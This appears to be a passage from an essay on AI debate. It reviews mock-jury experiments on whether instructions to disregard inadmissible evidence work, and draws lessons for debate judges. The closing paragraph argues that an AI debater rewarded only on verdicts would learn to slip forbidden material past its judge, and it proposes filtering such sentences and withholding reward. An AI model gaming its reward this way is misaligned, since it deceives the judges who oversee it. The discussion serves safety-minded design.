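Sklansky (2013), in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, thinks lawyers and psychologists are too pessimistic about whether evidentiary instructions work on jurors. He lists 33 published experiments, in which instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. Several compared jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction only with jurors who never heard the evidence, which tests whether the instruction completely removes the evidence's influence. Researchers also need a group that hears the evidence without the instruction to test whether the instruction reduces that influence at all.

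Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, included all three groups. Their participants listened to a deliberately ambiguous theft case. Some also heard about an illegal recording in which the defendant admitted taking the money. The researchers report odds, which correspond to these rates:

| What participants heard | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|
| No recording | 56% |
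| The recording, with no instruction | 94% |
| The recording, and an instruction to disregard it | 82% |
| The same, with an explanation that the recording violated the defendant's rights | 83% |
| The same, with a request to make an effort because ignoring it is hard | 75% |
| The same, with a 50-cent bonus for matching the majority who never heard it | 75% |

The recording raised the figure by 38 percentage points, from 56% to 94%, and the plain instruction lowered it by about 12 points, to 82%. The instruction therefore helped, but most of the recording's effect remained. The differences among the four instructions are small enough to be due to chance.

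Unlike rhetoric, however, a recorded confession is strong evidence that courts exclude to protect people's rights, and jurors who used it may have been more likely to reach the truth. Jurors seem to disregard evidence more readily when they think it is bad. In the studies Steblay and colleagues reviewed, instructions worked better when the judge said the material was unreliable or irrelevant to the case, and worse when the judge gave no reason or said the police had obtained it illegally. This fits the 83% in the table, where the explanation was about rights. A debate judge may likewise take a ban on emotive language more seriously after hearing how such language misleads people than after hearing only that the rules forbid it.

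Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found in *Jurors' Responses to Unusual Inadmissible Evidence* that mock jurors ignored inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. This is discouraging for rules that restrict rhetoric, because an advocate who breaks such a rule will do so with something memorable.

Some restrictions exclude evidence that turns out to have little effect on jurors. Engel and colleagues first studied prior convictions, which American courts usually keep from juries. They tried five versions, with different witnesses and increasingly damaging records, and none made a guilty verdict detectably more likely. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reported the same result for an old conviction in a murder case. The conviction made no significant difference among the 624 participants, so the standard instruction had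 no bias to correct, and it made no significant difference either.

They also tested a package of four measures. Jurors promised in advance to disregard inadmissible evidence and wrote advice for future jurors. Later the judge gave a reason for excluding the conviction, and the defense lawyer asked why the prosecution had needed to mention it. The odds of a guilty verdict were about a third lower than with the standard instruction alone, a difference that only just passed a lenient test of significance (one-tailed p = 0.049). The package also produced the lowest rate of guilty verdicts of any group, including the one that never heard about the conviction. If that difference is real, the package made jurors more lenient in general instead of removing the influence of the conviction.

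A warning can also make people more skeptical without making them more discerning. New Jersey judges give jurors a detailed instruction about the weaknesses of eyewitness memory. In an experiment reported in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, the instruction substantially reduced jurors' reliance on weak identifications but did not make them better at telling weak identifications from strong ones. A debate judge warned about rhetoric might similarly become harder to persuade, even with good reasons.

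Jurors seem better at setting aside material they should ignore when other jurors or a lawyer help them. Sklansky notes that juries who discuss a case tend to follow instructions better than people who decide alone, and that jurors remind each other to disregard inadmissible evidence. Most experiments, including those by Engel and Sandberg, left discussion out. Sandberg and colleagues describe two studies from 1997 in which a defense lawyer questioned the motives behind damaging material. In one, the lawyer criticized the press for printing it, and in the other, the prosecutor for bringing it up in court. Both times, jurors reached verdicts similar to those of jurors who had never come across the material. This criticism had to come from an advocate because a judge would have seemed biased.

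Objecting is also risky. Steblay and colleagues found that when a lawyer contests evidence and the judge then admits it, jurors give it more weight. In an experiment from the 1950s, jurors told to disregard a defendant's insurance awarded more money than jurors who heard about it without any objection. Lawyers therefore sometimes stay silent. John Antonio Poole received a life sentence in Michigan at 18 after his lawyer did not object to an inadmissible statement by his uncle. The appeals court did not fault the lawyer, because an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it. An AI debater that points out every loaded phrase might also help its opponent by drawing the judge's attention to those phrases.

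### What lawyers and students stand to lose

A lawyer who keeps breaking the rules can anger the judge, cause a mistrial or face professional discipline, and will probably appear in the same courthouse again. Student debaters also meet the same judges all season. Some of the restraint in these records may come from such pressures rather than the rules on persuasion.

However, the penalties are limited in practice. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?* warns lawyers to watch for opponents who "slip in" forbidden material, and notes that appeals courts reverse few verdicts once the judge has told the jury to disregard it. Since the material usually still has some influence on jurors after that instruction, a lawyer can benefit from introducing it even after being caught.

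Unlike a lawyer, an AI debater in training has no career to protect. If its reward depends only on the verdict, it will learn to slip in forbidden material whenever that wins more often than it loses, and it can try far more variations than a lawyer could in a lifetime. Even the OpenAI team's human debaters kept finding new exploits within months. But a designer can use a program to delete a forbidden sentence before the judge reads it, so the judge needn't be told to disregard it, and to withhold the whole reward for that debate, which no court can do. This works for rules whose breaches are easy to recognize, such as a word limit or a ban on new arguments in the last speech, but it would not have caught the question about brake checks.
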